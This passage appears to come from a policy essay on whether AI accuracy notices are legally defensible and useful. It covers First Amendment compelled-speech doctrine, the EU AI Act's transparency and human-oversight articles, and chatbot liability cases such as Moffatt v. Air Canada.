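The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, argued that the bill's vague label requirement and broad definition of AI raised major First Amendment concerns. It made the compelled-speech argument more fully in testimony against a different New York bill, on social media labels. There, it objected that the state was forcing private companies to display "government-authored messages" about harms on which scientists disagree. The AI bill was less intrusive in one respect, because it let companies choose their own words.

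Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make sellers disclose facts about their own products. The leading case, *Zauderer* (1985), concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe costs. Courts apply a lenient test if the required statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and concerns the seller's own goods or services. They then uphold the rule if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Laws that restrict commercial speech face intermediate scrutiny, a stricter test under which the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest.

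Judge Jed Rakoff applied the lenient test in October 2025 to another New York law, which makes businesses tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025) reproduces much of his ruling. The retailers who sued argued that the disclosure would make algorithms seem dangerous. Rakoff replied that the disclosure was literally true wherever the law required it, that a fact is not controversial just because a company dislikes it, and that the retailers were free to add their own views. He contrasted the disclosure with a warning that a chemical was "known" to cause cancer, which another court had found misleading because the law used "known" in a sense ordinary readers would not understand.

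By this reasoning, a notice on a general chatbot should qualify easily. It is true and concerns the company's own product, and OpenAI already posts one voluntarily. CCIA argued that courts allow mandatory warnings only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible". But the pricing disclosure didn't depend on any science, and nobody seriously disputes that chatbots make mistakes. A notice on an image generator is harder to defend because it is unclear what deception it would prevent.

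The choice of legal test matters because the evidence that general disclaimers improve people's decisions is mixed. Under *Zauderer*, New York would need to show only a reasonable connection between the notice and the problem, while intermediate scrutiny would require it to show that the notice directly helps. The companies' lawyers could then cite the trials in which warnings made no detectable difference.

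The retailers appealed, and the National Retail Federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) argues that the stricter test should apply. In February 2026, the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the law with the appeals court, the Second Circuit. In August the same court struck down a New York City law that forced food delivery apps to give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the judges distinguished this from a requirement to disclose information about the apps' own services. An accuracy notice would be a disclosure about a company's own service, which is easier to defend.

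Other recent rulings in New York also suggest that disclosure rules are legally safer than restrictions. A federal judge upheld a law that makes social media companies reveal their content-moderation policies (Law360, *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*). In September another judge temporarily blocked a law on software that recommends rents to landlords. The judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, but called the decision a "close call" (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). No court has ruled on the AI notice. A bill limited to systems that people use for information would probably survive, unless the Second Circuit sides with the retailers.

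### What the notice would have changed

The bill would have changed very little for ChatGPT's users. Campbell notes that ChatGPT already displays a warning, whereas Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had its warning only in the terms of service, not on the screen where users type. The bill would have required one there. It would also have applied to smaller companies that build products on other firms' models, and to employers' internal tools.

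New York City's chatbot for business owners shows the limits of a visible warning. It warned users that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased" information and that its answers weren't legal advice. Fortune (2024) reports that it still suggested an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. An owner who took the warnings seriously would have had to look up the law, which the chatbot was supposed to make unnecessary. Nobody has measured how many owners checked the advice and how many followed it.

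The best argument for a mandate is that companies can quietly drop voluntary warnings, as happened with medical advice. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to successive language models and searched the answers for disclaimers, such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models that interpreted medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

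This decline is a weaker argument for New York's bill than it first appears, because the researchers counted disclaimers inside the answers, while one permanent line under the chat box would have satisfied the bill. A company could have complied while removing every medical disclaimer from its answers. The models also became more accurate on the medical images as the disclaimers disappeared, so some of the lost warnings would have been attached to good answers. Still, a disclaimer that appears on medical questions but not on recipes is at least somewhat targeted, and requiring companies to keep such disclaimers would do more than requiring another permanent line.

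Requiring the notice on general chatbots seems mildly worthwhile. It costs almost nothing to display, it would reach people who have never seen one, and Bo and colleagues' result on the LSAT questions does not rule out a small benefit for new users. But most lawyers and analysts who use these tools every day have already seen it hundreds of times, so they would gain the least.

### What the EU AI Act requires instead

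The AI Act's most demanding duties apply to certain uses of AI, which it calls high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys credit-scoring software, for example, is a deployer.

| Rule | Who gets the information | What they should learn |
|---|---|---|
| New York's A 3411-B (vetoed) | Every user of a generative AI system | Its outputs may be inaccurate |
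| EU Article 13 | Deployers of high-risk systems | How accurate the system is, and what could make it less so |
| EU Article 14 | The people who oversee high-risk systems | The system's limits, and their own tendency to rely on it too much |
| EU Article 50 | People who interact directly with an AI system | They are dealing with AI |

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state how accurate the deployer can expect the system to be, the metrics used to measure that accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover performance for specific groups of people. The bank might learn, for example, that its software is right about 90% of salaried applicants but only 75% of the self-employed. This is much more useful than "may be inaccurate" because it shows the bank which applications to check more closely.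 Specific figures also worked better than vague wording in the FTC's advertising studies.

However, the information goes to the bank, and a loan officer may never see it unless the bank passes it on. It also describes groups of cases, so the officer can't use it to determine whether the software is right about a particular applicant.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

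The Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but awareness is a weak remedy for it. In the trial in Pakistan, flawed recommendations misled even doctors with 20 hours of AI training. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that awareness is also difficult to enforce, and that the Act puts the duty on providers even though much of the bias depends on the workplace. However good a provider's manual is, the bank decides how long an officer has for each application. The paper calls for the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research into how people use AI, and to hold deployers responsible too.

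Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of ordinary chatbots to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. Someone who opens ChatGPT on purpose presumably knows, so the requirement may add nothing in that case. The article doesn't require any mention of errors. It also requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption gives publishers a reason to review AI text, but the Act can't guarantee that reviewers check the sources.

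### Which legal and financial uses count as high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes three that matter for law and finance. The first is software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, except systems that detect fraud. The second is software that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The third is software that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case, and similar tools used in alternative dispute resolution.

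Many of the best-known failures involved uses of AI that aren't on the high-risk list. A judge's AI research assistant is high-risk, but the same tool generally isn't when a lawyer uses it to write a brief for that judge. Predicting a share price, valuing a company and writing a consulting report aren't on the list either. This is partly reasonable, because the Act focuses on decisions that directly affect people's rights, and a judge can in principle catch a lawyer's false citation. But the professionals most likely to paste a chatbot's answer into their work get no accuracy figures under Article 13.

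The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody yet knows whether Articles 13 and 14 improve decisions. The delay gives researchers time to measure how often loan officers and judges accept wrong recommendations before the rules apply, so that they can compare the rates afterwards.

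### Does a notice protect the organisation that posts it?

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

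In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

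Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as a sign that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection from liability. The general lesson is reasonable, but the decision did not depend on an accuracy notice. The tribunal found that Moffatt had no reason to check the chatbot's answer. A prominent warning that the chatbot might be wrong could have provided one, and might have given Air Canada a better defence. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. And since the conversation took place in the month ChatGPT launched, the airline's chatbot was probably an older kind of program.

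A notice did help OpenAI in a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. The radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the reply as fact. The other grounds were that the journalist had quickly established that the story was false and never published it, and that Walters could not show that it had harmed him.

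Gonzalez and Vanel proposed New York's notice after a chatbot falsely accused them of harassment. The Georgia ruling came from one trial court, but if other courts followed it, a conspicuous notice could make it harder for people in their position to sue the company responsible. A future bill could deal with this by stating that posting the notice is no defence to a claim over false output.

### Utah's rule for licensed professions

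Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 required people in licensed occupations to disclose prominently when a client was interacting with generative AI as part of the professional's services. In 2025 the legislature limited the requirement to high-risk interactions. These include conversations in which the AI collects sensitive information, such as health or financial data, and gives personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for an important financial, legal or medical decision. The professional must make the disclosure at the start, aloud in a spoken conversation and in writing in a written one.

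The amendment was sensible because a client booking an appointment has little need to know that the scheduler is a chatbot, and fewer disclosures make the remaining ones easier to notice. But Utah's rule, like Article 50, requires only that people be told they are dealing with AI.

Utah's disclosure rule also applies only when the client interacts with the AI. An accountant who has a chatbot draft a tax memo and then emails it under her own name apparently has nothing to disclose, although an error in the memo would do the same damage. The rule may not cover lawyers at all, because it applies to occupations licensed through Utah's Department of Commerce, and the state's Supreme Court oversees lawyer licensing.

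Another part of Utah's law may matter more to clients. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection rules can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the offending statement, even if the business posted a notice. Air Canada tried much the same argument in British Columbia.
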